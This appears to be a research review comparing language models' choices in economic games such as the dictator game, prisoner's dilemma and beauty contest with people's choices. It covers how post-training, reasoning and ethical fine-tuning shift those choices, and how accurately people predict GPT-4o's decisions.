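Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models both games in nearly identical words. Five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) offered less in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game. The other five (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1) generally offered more in the ultimatum game, as people do. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish player of economic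 theory. It almost always gave nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee.

Polachek and colleagues compared the models' offers with those people made in a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Four models consistently offered more than the human proposers, two consistently offered less, and the other four offered more at some sums and less at others.

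Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to encourage low offers so they could see when responders would refuse. The models received the same wording, so a model may look generous in this comparison because the wording affected it less than it affected people.

### Generosity and cooperation

Giving in a dictator game and cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma both lower the player's own payoff and raise someone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice may also depend on what they expect the other player to do.

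Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, separated the two reasons with a one-shot dilemma. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before replying. Each player earns 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 5 and the defector earns 50.

The second player faces no uncertainty, so the decision is close to the choice in a dictator game. If the first player has cooperated, the second can take 50 and leave 5, or take 30 and leave 30. The first player has to guess the reply. Suppose the second player always defects if the first defects, and cooperates with probability q if the first cooperates. Cooperating first then earns 5 + 25q on average, against 10 for defecting, so even a selfish first player should cooperate if q is above 0.2.

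Bauer and colleagues collected 200 sets of answers from each of two models in the summer of 2023. Each set included a first move and a reply to each of the two possible first moves. The human answers came from an earlier experiment with the same game.

| Choice | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 24% | 88% | 57% |
| As second player, always cooperates | 35.5% | 64% | 9% |
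| As second player, cooperates only after cooperation | 29.5% | 29% | 38% |
| As second player, cooperates only after defection | 34% | 4.5% | 6% |
| As second player, never cooperates | 1% | 2.5% | 47% |

GPT-4 answered cooperation with cooperation 93% of the time (the sum of the second and third rows), about twice as often as people did. This fits its even splits in the dictator game. GPT-4 also usually cooperated with a first player who had defected. Doing so lowers the second player's payoff by 5 and raises the defector's by 40, so it makes sense for someone who wants the largest total, but very few people do it.

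Both models expected people to cooperate more than the human participants expected, though GPT-4's expectations were closer to the participants'. This optimism may explain some of GPT-4's cooperation as first player, but it can't explain GPT-4's choices as second player, because the second player already knows what the first has done.

GPT-3.5 cooperated less than people as first player but more as second player, and in a third of its answers it cooperated only with defectors. In Mei and colleagues' dilemma, the same model family opened with cooperation more often than people did. The two dilemmas differed in their payoffs, prompts and number of rounds, so either cooperation rate could be a poor predictor of GPT-3.5's choices in another dilemma.

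The trust game also separates the first player's willingness to send money in the hope of a return from the second player's generosity in giving some back. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Their human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment.

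In a single round, the models sent similar amounts to people, but the amounts they returned were less like people's. When not told to play a selfish or unselfish character, ChatGPT-4 showed more trust and returned more than people did. On these measures, Claude and Bard were sometimes higher than people and sometimes lower. Ou and colleagues had each model play 30 games against itself in one conversation, so its later answers may have depended on earlier ones.

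### Playing the same partner again

When two players meet repeatedly, they can reward or punish each other's earlier choices. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models from 2022 and 2023 play 1,224 ten-round games against each other. Each player had two options in every game. Akata and colleagues scored a model by the points it earned, as a share of what it could have earned if both players had always chosen what was best for it.

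GPT-4 had the highest overall score. It scored 0.87 in prisoner's dilemma-type games and 0.80 in the group that includes Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. These scores measure how well the model did for itself, so a model can score high while playing very differently from people.

In one study's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points a round and mutual defection earned each 5. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. But when a partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. It earned 90 points and its partner 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in those nine rounds, it would have earned 72 points and its partner 82, a combined total 54 points higher.

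GPT-4's unforgiving play earned it more, so it was a mistake only if GPT-4 was supposed to act in its partner's interest too. Its play also depended on the prompt. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people tend to do when told the same. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots often returned to cooperation even while the other player kept defecting.

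GPT-4's choices in Battle of the Sexes are harder to defend. The players earn points only if they pick the same option. One option gives 10 points to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other gives 7 and 10. People often take turns, which earns each player an average of 8.5 points a round. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it 10 points, even when its partner was a simple program that took turns. The two matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points and its partner 3.5. Taking turns would have been better for GPT-4 even if it cared only about its own points.

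Akata and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 had failed to detect the pattern. When they asked it to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round. When it observed two other players instead, it did so from the third round. But it didn't use its predictions about its partner when choosing its own moves.

Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before making its own led it to take turns from the fifth round and raised the share of rounds in which their choices matched from 50% to 80%. The same prompt also improved its coordination with human players.

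### Do models differ from people in one direction?

Tests of multiple models, including newer ones, don't support a general rule that models are more generous and cooperative than people, although GPT-4's results from 2023 suggest one. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The newest models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

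Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The next table shows how often three of the models cooperated in these games, alongside human figures that Affonso takes from earlier research.

| Player | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |
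| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| People | About 37% (one-shot dilemmas) | – | – | 10% to 20% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 fall on opposite sides of the human figure, but the overall rates are not strictly comparable because the two models were tested differently. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played against each other and against fixed strategies such as "always defect". Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against the fixed strategies, and only once for each combination of game and strategy.

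How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends heavily on its opponents. The table's figures imply that, after the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 93% of the time with a partner that always cooperates and about 5% of the time with one that always defects. GPT-5 Nano would rarely cooperate with either, so different opponents would not have made it cooperative. The human figure is only a rough benchmark for both models because it comes from one-shot games, in which players cannot reward cooperation later.

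Newer models were not consistently closer to people. Among OpenAI's small models, the overall cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Four larger Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 40%. Switching to a newer or cheaper model from the same company could therefore change how often the model cooperates by a large amount.

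Cooperation and generosity often went together. Claude models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games. OpenAI's newest models offered less, and they also demanded more in a bargaining game in which both players name the share they want. But DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' dictator games, cooperated at a steady, middling rate in Affonso's games. A selfish player may do the same, because cooperation can earn rewards in later rounds, while giving money away in a dictator game can't.

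The last round helps to separate these motives, because a partner can't reward or punish a player afterward. A purely selfish player should therefore defect. If both players see this, cooperating in the ninth round can't influence the tenth, so they should defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

People don't follow this reasoning all the way, but many do defect at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell more sharply than people's. It cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated close to 100% of the time in the first round and still did so in 57% of last rounds, far more often than people.

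Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or may not apply backward induction to it. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4 also didn't change its behaviour in the last round in Akata and colleagues' experiments, even though it was quick to defect once a partner had.

### How many steps ahead do models think?

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player's choice depends much more on what they expect others to do than on concern for them. Economists describe these expectations by levels of reasoning. Level-0 players pick at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and so guesses 22. A level-3 player guesses 15, and the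 guesses approach zero as the levels rise.

According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), the most common human guesses are at levels 1 and 2. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) uses a version in which players expect the others to be at a mix of all the levels below their own. For example, a player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average guess of about 42 and guesses 28.

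Guessing at a higher level can give a worse result. Among He and colleagues' participants, a level-1 guess of 33 would have missed the target by 1, and a level-3 guess of 15 would have missed it by 19. A model that guesses at a higher level than people do may therefore differ from them and also be less likely to beat them.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) note in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* that several studies from 2024 found models reasoned at least as deeply as people in beauty contests. The newer models in Affonso's study also reasoned through several levels, in a game where people typically start with guesses around 37.

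How well such reasoning works depends on the opponents, which in most studies have been other models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) instead sets models against recorded human play from MobLab. Each player learns after every round whether they won, so a model that starts too low can adjust.

Success in a famous game may also come from memory. Gao, Burtch and colleagues found that models could recite the instructions of classic games that test levels of reasoning, but not those of the less well-known 11–20 game, so they used that one.

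In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point and counts as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39 and counts as level 1. The best response to 19 is 18, which earns 38 and counts as level 2.

No single request is safe from being undercut this way, so game theory predicts a mixture of requests. Asking for 19 instead of 20 gives up 1 shekel for a chance at 20 more, so the two are equally good if the other player asks for 20 exactly 5% of the time. Repeating this calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15.

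Between February and April 2024, Gao, Burtch and colleagues had eight models play the game 1,000 times each and compared their requests with those of 108 people in the 2012 experiment that introduced it. People typically requested 17, which corresponds to level 3. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, amounts that game theory predicts for only 15% of requests. GPT-3.5's requests covered all the levels and varied more than people's. No model reproduced the human distribution, and larger models were not reliably closer to it.

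A player might ask for 19 or 20 out of caution rather than shallow reasoning, because a lower request gives up more guaranteed money. One variant tests this by making every request from 11 to 19 give up the same amount. A player who had stopped at 19 to save money should now go lower, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as before. Their answers also stayed the same in another variant, in which a player who asks for 20 earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. People ask for 19 more often in that variant.

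Gao, Burtch and colleagues tried several ways of making the models more human-like, such as asking them to reason step by step or showing them examples of human answers. Only a version of GPT-4o trained further on human answers reproduced the human distribution, and the researchers believe it merely copied the published results.

These results may not hold for newer models that reason at length before answering. Affonso included the 11–20 game but combined it with beauty contests and other games into one score for strategic depth, which can't show whether a model's requests in the 11–20 game are distributed like people's. The 25 models scored between 0.54 and 0.90, so they differed much less on this score than in how often they cooperated.

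People still did better than models in a 2026 tournament of Colonel Blotto. In this game, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Every division loses to some other division, so players have to anticipate what their opponents will do. According to *Not Yet* (2026), the models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped than people's. People more often reasoned to an intermediate depth, which suited the opponents they met. Players who reasoned less or more deeply than the tournament required had no clear advantage over those who used the most primitive strategies.

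## Why do models choose differently from people, and how stable are their choices?

A language model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. This second stage, post-training, could make a model choose differently from people, because people often approve of one choice and make another. Models may also choose differently because their training text contains many descriptions of famous games, and because newer models reason before they answer.

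### Post-training

Developers commonly reward the model for approved answers and penalise it for moving too far from the base model, meaning the model before post-training. In theory, the best compromise between the two multiplies each answer's old probability by

exp(reward / c)

and rescales the results to add up to one, where c is the strength of the penalty. Take a base model that gives a stranger nothing 40% of the time and half the money 60% of the time. If the even split earns one more point of reward and c is 0.5, the probability of an even split rises from 60% to 92%. The model still knows that some people keep everything, but it rarely does so itself.

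In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting people's decisions. They used 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its post-trained version, and 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In some games, people bargained over a sum of money or the price of a good. In others, they decided whether to buy from a seller who might be lying about quality. People also played the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes against GPT-4 in experiments by Akata and colleagues.

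For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible move. They counted a model as the better predictor in a pair if its probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. They left out comparisons in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on permitted moves, or in which both predicted poorly. In the remaining 235, the base model was the better predictor 213 times.

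The format of the prompt doesn't explain this result. Base models still won about 5 to 1 whether both models received plain text or both received the chat format designed for the post-trained model. In the bargaining and price games, telling the models to predict a human's move or to play a selfish character also made little difference.

However, the post-trained models did better when there was no history to take into account:

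| Setting | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Buying from a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Buying from a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
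| One-shot games with two options each | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training favours the choices people think they should make. In later rounds, people retaliate, return favours and stop trusting liars, and training on approved answers gives these moves too little weight. In one-shot games, people's choices are closer to the game-theoretic solution, and so are those of post-trained models. Post-training may also reinforce the textbook answer to one-shot games, since these games are common in textbooks, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

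All ten problems in He and colleagues' experiment are one-shot, so the lower rows of the table apply, and in those rows post-training improved predictions. But a correlation only measures whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. A model that was always 30 points more likely to cooperate than people would have a perfect correlation. Post-training could therefore improve a model's predictions in one-shot games while making its own choices more generous than people's.

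### Training for ethical conduct

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured how ethical training changes risk-taking. They started with an early version of Mistral 7B, an open model with few built-in restrictions, and fine-tuned it on 178 examples that contrast a harmless, helpful or honest answer with a bad one. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. After the training, the model answered nearly all ethical questions correctly, up from about half.

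Ouyang and colleagues gave the model each risk task 100 times before and after this training.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars out of 10 put into a bet with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in a share index fund instead of Treasury bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

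The bet in the second row resembles He and colleagues' first risk problem but has somewhat better odds. People wagered 32% of their tokens in that problem, while Mistral went from wagering 57% of its money to 11%. A model can therefore start out bolder than people and end up more cautious, and a better ethics score doesn't mean its choices are closer to theirs.

Instructions did not always undo the new caution. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to love risk, the original model put $8.16 of its $10 into the bet and the fully trained version put in nothing. But a version trained only on the harmlessness examples put in $9.00, more than the original.

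Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama and Qwen in the same way. Across all five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the task. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on ethics, and its choices hardly changed.

Because this estimate comes from only five models, it depends heavily on Mistral, which had the largest gain in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk-taking. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, so the training changed more than its ethics. Comparing the same model before and after training also can't show whether the ethical content mattered, or whether other short, narrow training would have had a similar effect. Among models from different developers, safety rankings explained less than a tenth of the differences in risk-taking on two of the tasks.

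Post-training can change how much risk a model takes, but it doesn't always make the model more cautious, as Buchanan and Foster showed by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8B).

### Familiar games

A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment might repeat the published result instead of working out what to do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models by keeping the game recognisable but changing the payoffs so that the familiar choice was no longer a good one.

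In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points, and a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Each model faced the same offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points, in the standard and altered games.

Only the one model trained to reason put its cut-off where the new payoffs required. Two models moved their cut-offs part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear cut-off. Another model had a cut-off only in the altered game, where it used the cut-off people use in the original. One would expect this from a model repeating a published finding. The other failures look more like difficulty using the payoffs at all.

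Bin Tareaf also found that, in a ten-round public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did by the end. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-trained models predict people less well when there is a history of play.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a similar test. They kept the cover story of their prisoner's dilemma but changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best whatever the other player did. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one explanation, GPT-4o called defection safer because both players had defected in the previous round. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time.

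These newer models reason before answering, but they also differ from the older ones in size and training. When de Melo and colleagues reduced how much the newer models could reason, those models still did better than the older ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training rather than from the reasoning in each round.

Making an everyday situation look more like a textbook game can also change what models do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding numerical payoffs to realistic stories made 14 models choose the self-interested answer of game theory more often, by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and the option with the best total outcome less often, by 10.6 points. This may have happened because the payoffs made the stories resemble textbook games, or because they made the stakes clearer. A direct test of familiarity would compare two models trained on the same text,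 except that one model's text would leave out descriptions of famous games.

### Answering at once or after reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied how much a single model reasoned. They gave GPT-4o a one-shot public goods game with the same returns as in Mei and colleagues' experiment, but each player had to contribute everything or nothing.

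GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it first went through 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop occurred within the first five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%.

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The original question does not specify how much the player should care about others. Reasoning may therefore have lowered cooperation partly by adding a selfish goal, rather than by helping the model pursue the goal it already had.

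Li and Shirado also compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts, giving each model each game 100 times.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
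| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Every reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart, which brought it closer to the 27% that participants gave on average in the study by He and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 came within a point of that average, but its gifts varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 4 points compared with 26.

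In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning did not bring models closer to people. He and colleagues' participants cooperated 57% of the time. GPT-4o's cooperation rate was 38 percentage points higher, and that of the reasoning model o1 was 41 points lower, although the two studies used different payoffs.

Cooperation barely changed between the two Claude rows, the only pair that compares the same model with its reasoning feature off and on. The models in the other pairs also differ in training, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) has the same problem. It found that ordinary models kept up human-like cooperation in a public goods game with punishment, while reasoning models often did not.

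Newer reasoning models do cooperate in repeated games. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, compared with 43% to 57% for the three older models. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a forgiving partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

Reasoning doesn't push every model towards selfishness. In the last round against a forgiving partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, while GPT-5.2 always defected, as a selfish player would. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if the partner had a bad one. Reasoning also didn't have a uniform effect on risk aversion in Buchanan and Foster's tests.

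### Is there a stable preference to measure?

A model has a preference to compare with people's only if its choices don't change with every small change in the question. The evidence on this is mixed, but models that take more risk than others tend to do so when more money is at stake too. Ouyang and colleagues ranked 50 models by how much risk they took, then multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100. In the choice between a share fund and bonds, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. For the bet and the six gambles, it explained between 45% and 64%.

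Bin Tareaf separated changes in presentation from changes in content. Presenting the same information differently, for example by using names instead of letters for the players, changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by describing the actions in moral terms or asking for step-by-step reasoning, did so in 56 of 111. Most models were therefore fairly stable under changes that shouldn't matter. But one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions.

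### Separating preferences from errors

A preference could also be stable and still be hard to see in a model's choices. A model that contributes little to a shared pot may be selfish, may have failed to think about later rounds, or may have made a mistake. Abels and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They assumed that a model values an outcome at

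m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome

The weight on the partner's payoff, a, measures altruism. It is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who cares only about the partner's money. The weights m, e and v show how much money, inequality and the environment matter relative to one another. A negative e means the player likes inequality.

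Abels and colleagues then allowed for five ways in which choices can depart from these values. A model may pick the better option only somewhat more often than a worse one, give later rounds too little weight, sometimes look only one round ahead, tend to repeat its last move, or occasionally choose at random. They estimated the preferences and these tendencies together, looking for the combination that made the observed choices most probable.

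The design of the games helps distinguish the explanations. Abels and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios per game ten times, which shows how much a model's choices vary under identical conditions. They varied the number of rounds because short-sightedness cannot matter when only one round remains. They also told the model exactly how its partner would play, so a low contribution could not come from pessimism about an unknown partner.

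In each round of the three games, both players receive 10 tokens. One is a two-player version of the public goods game. The other two work as follows:

- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock. Drawing too much lowers the return for both and can destroy the stock.

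Each choice also has an environmental effect, which the players see but which doesn't change their earnings.

Abels and colleagues also estimated the same preferences from standard elicitation tasks, which are one-off choices such as dividing money with another person or giving up money to cancel pollution permits. Models without a persona valued the partner's money about as much as their own in these tasks, but their altruism was close to zero in the games. They also put a high weight on the environment in the tasks and cared less about it in the games. They gave little weight to inequality in either setting.

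Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because all three models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the tasks predicted in the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan for. Abels and colleagues suggest that isolated choices may reveal different preferences than situations where several goals conflict and the result also depends on someone else. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the games and tasks also present outcomes differently.

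Researchers trust such tasks for people because the scores are reliable and predict what people do when real money is at stake. Abels and colleagues' results suggest that this trust may be misplaced for models. A model that divides money equally in a questionnaire may still put its own earnings first in a game.

Abels and colleagues tested whether models' preferences and habits carry over between games by using estimates from one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that assumes a model with a persona pursues exactly the goals in its instructions and never makes a mistake. The estimates usually predicted the model's choices at least as well as the benchmark did. Those from the collective-risk dilemma worked best, possibly because it shares features with both other games: contributing has a personal cost, and enough contributions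 prevent a loss.

The carry-over was limited. When the models were told to care only about the environment, their average weight on it was 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. Each game also had only one wording and a partner whose behaviour the model knew in advance, so the estimates may not hold for other wordings or unpredictable partners.

### What one measured gap tells a user

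The 38-point gap between GPT-4o and people in the prisoner's dilemma is useful to someone who wants GPT-4o to make a similar one-shot decision without reasoning first. It would mislead someone using o1, whose gap was about as large in the opposite direction. The gap doesn't show that GPT-4o is altruistic, since a model can cooperate because it is concerned for the other player, because it learned a tendency to cooperate in post-training, or because it misread the payoffs. These causes would lead to different choices if the payoffs changed. A user can learn more by testing the model on a problem close to the real one, with the same prompt and amount of reasoning, and repeating the test when the model changes.

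A model that is closer to the human average does not always match individual users better. In a group where 57% of people cooperate, a model that cooperates 57% of the time, regardless of whom it acts for, matches the group's average exactly and makes the user's own choice 51% of the time. A model that cooperates 95% of the time, as GPT-4o does, makes the user's choice 56% of the time, because it nearly always agrees with the cooperators, who are the majority. However, it would give defectors the choice they wanted only 5% of the time.

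## How well do people predict a model's choices?

To find out how closely people expect a model's choices to match human ones, He and colleagues asked 300 people to predict GPT-4o's choices in the ten problems described earlier. They recruited the participants in January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All lived in the United States and had completed at least ten earlier studies, with an approval rate of at least 95%. They used generative AI on an average of two days a week. The experiment took about 13 minutes and paid an average of $4.15, including a fixed $2.70.

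In the first part, participants made nine of the choices for real money, in random order. In the second part, they learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions, plus the 200-token dictator game, on behalf of a user. They then predicted its average answer to each of the ten questions. They saw the instructions the chatbot had received but did not learn which chatbot it was. They found out how much they had earned only at the end.

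A prediction earned 100 tokens, or ten cents, if it was within 10% of the model's average answer. The winning range was therefore much narrower when the average was small. GPT-4o wagered 11.77 tokens on average in the first risk problem, so only predictions of 11 or 12 would pay, while in the 100-token dictator game anything from 45 to 53 would. This gave participants who were unsure a reason to guess high. Few are likely to have worked this out for ten cents, and in the dictator games guessing high would have brought their predictions closer to GPT-4o's average.

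The instructions shown to participants asked for an answer "in exactly the requested format", but they did not say that the chatbot had to answer without reasoning first. Some participants may therefore have imagined a chatbot that reasons before it answers. This can matter a lot, because GPT-4o became far less cooperative in Li and Shirado's public goods game when it reasoned first.

### What participants chose and what they predicted

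The last column of the next table gives the relative prediction accuracy (RPA), which is 0 if the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 if it equals the model's average choice.

| Problem | Average human choice | Average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First risk problem (tokens wagered out of 100) | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 |
| Second risk problem (out of 200) | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 |
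| Delay (tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days) | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 |
| Dictator game, 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 |
| Dictator game, 200 tokens | – | 62.32 | 95.76 | – |
| Dictator game, 300 tokens | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.161 |
| Doubled dictator game | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 |
| Halved dictator game | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.170 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (% cooperating) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 |
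| Beauty contest | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 |

In all nine problems where a human choice was available for comparison, the average prediction was much closer to that choice than to GPT-4o's. There is no RPA for the 200-token dictator game because participants never played it. They gave about 27% of their tokens in both the 100-token and the 300-token versions, so they would probably have given about 54 in the 200-token version. They predicted that GPT-4o would give 62, which is about a fifth of the way from that estimate to the 96 it gave. The fraction was similar in the other two versions.

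Participants also underestimated how much GPT-4o's choices change with the terms of a problem. Compared with the plain 100-token dictator game, GPT-4o gave 15 tokens more when the stranger received double and 10 fewer when the stranger received half. People's own gifts hardly changed, and their predictions of GPT-4o's gifts rose by only 1 token in the first case and fell by only 2 in the second. Similarly, in the risk problems, GPT-4o wagered 12% of its tokens at the poorer odds and 62% at the better ones. People wagered 32% and 46% themselves, and predicted that GPT-4o would wager 36% and 48%.

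Measured in tokens, the gap between people's predictions and the model's choices was largest in the delay problem. Participants wanted twice as much money to wait another month, and they predicted nearly as large an increase for GPT-4o. The actual increase was only 17%.

GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time in this prisoner's dilemma and 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's. The model answered at once in both, but the prompts and payoffs differed. An expectation of 51% is much too high for the first dilemma and would have been much too low for the second, so a person can't correct this error by learning a single cooperation rate for GPT-4o.

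### How far did predictions move towards the model?

He and colleagues calculate RPA from three averages, the human choice X, the prediction P and the model's choice Y:

RPA = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

In the first risk problem, the prediction was 24.71 tokens from GPT-4o's choice (36.48 − 11.77) and 4.49 tokens from the human choice (36.48 − 31.99). RPA is therefore 1 − 24.71/(24.71 + 4.49), or 0.154.

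When the prediction lies between the human choice and the model's, the two distances add up to the gap between those choices, so RPA is the share of that gap that the prediction covers. In the 100-token dictator game, for example, the gap is 21.67 tokens and the prediction covers 4.41 of them, or 20%.

The first risk problem doesn't fit this reading. GPT-4o wagered less than people did, but people predicted that it would wager more. Keeping the signs shows the mistake:

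(P − X) / (Y − X) = (36.48 − 31.99) / (11.77 − 31.99) = −0.22

The average prediction moved away from GPT-4o by 22% of the gap. Because RPA uses absolute values, the resulting score of 0.154 looks like a small move towards the model. The other eight predictions did move towards GPT-4o, by between 8% and 20% of the gap.

RPA is also meant to estimate a parameter, r, in He and colleagues' theory. They assume that the average prediction is

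average human choice + r × bias

where the bias is the model's choice minus the average human choice. If r is 1, people fully anticipate the bias. If r is 0, they expect the model to choose as the average person does. Anthropomorphic projection, the tendency to expect a model's choices to lie closer to the human average than they do, means that r is below 1.

The theory restricts r to values between 0 and 1, where RPA converges on r as the number of participants grows. For a negative r, the formula gives |r| / (1 + 2|r|), so an r of −0.22 produces 0.22/1.44, or about 0.15, as shown in the table.

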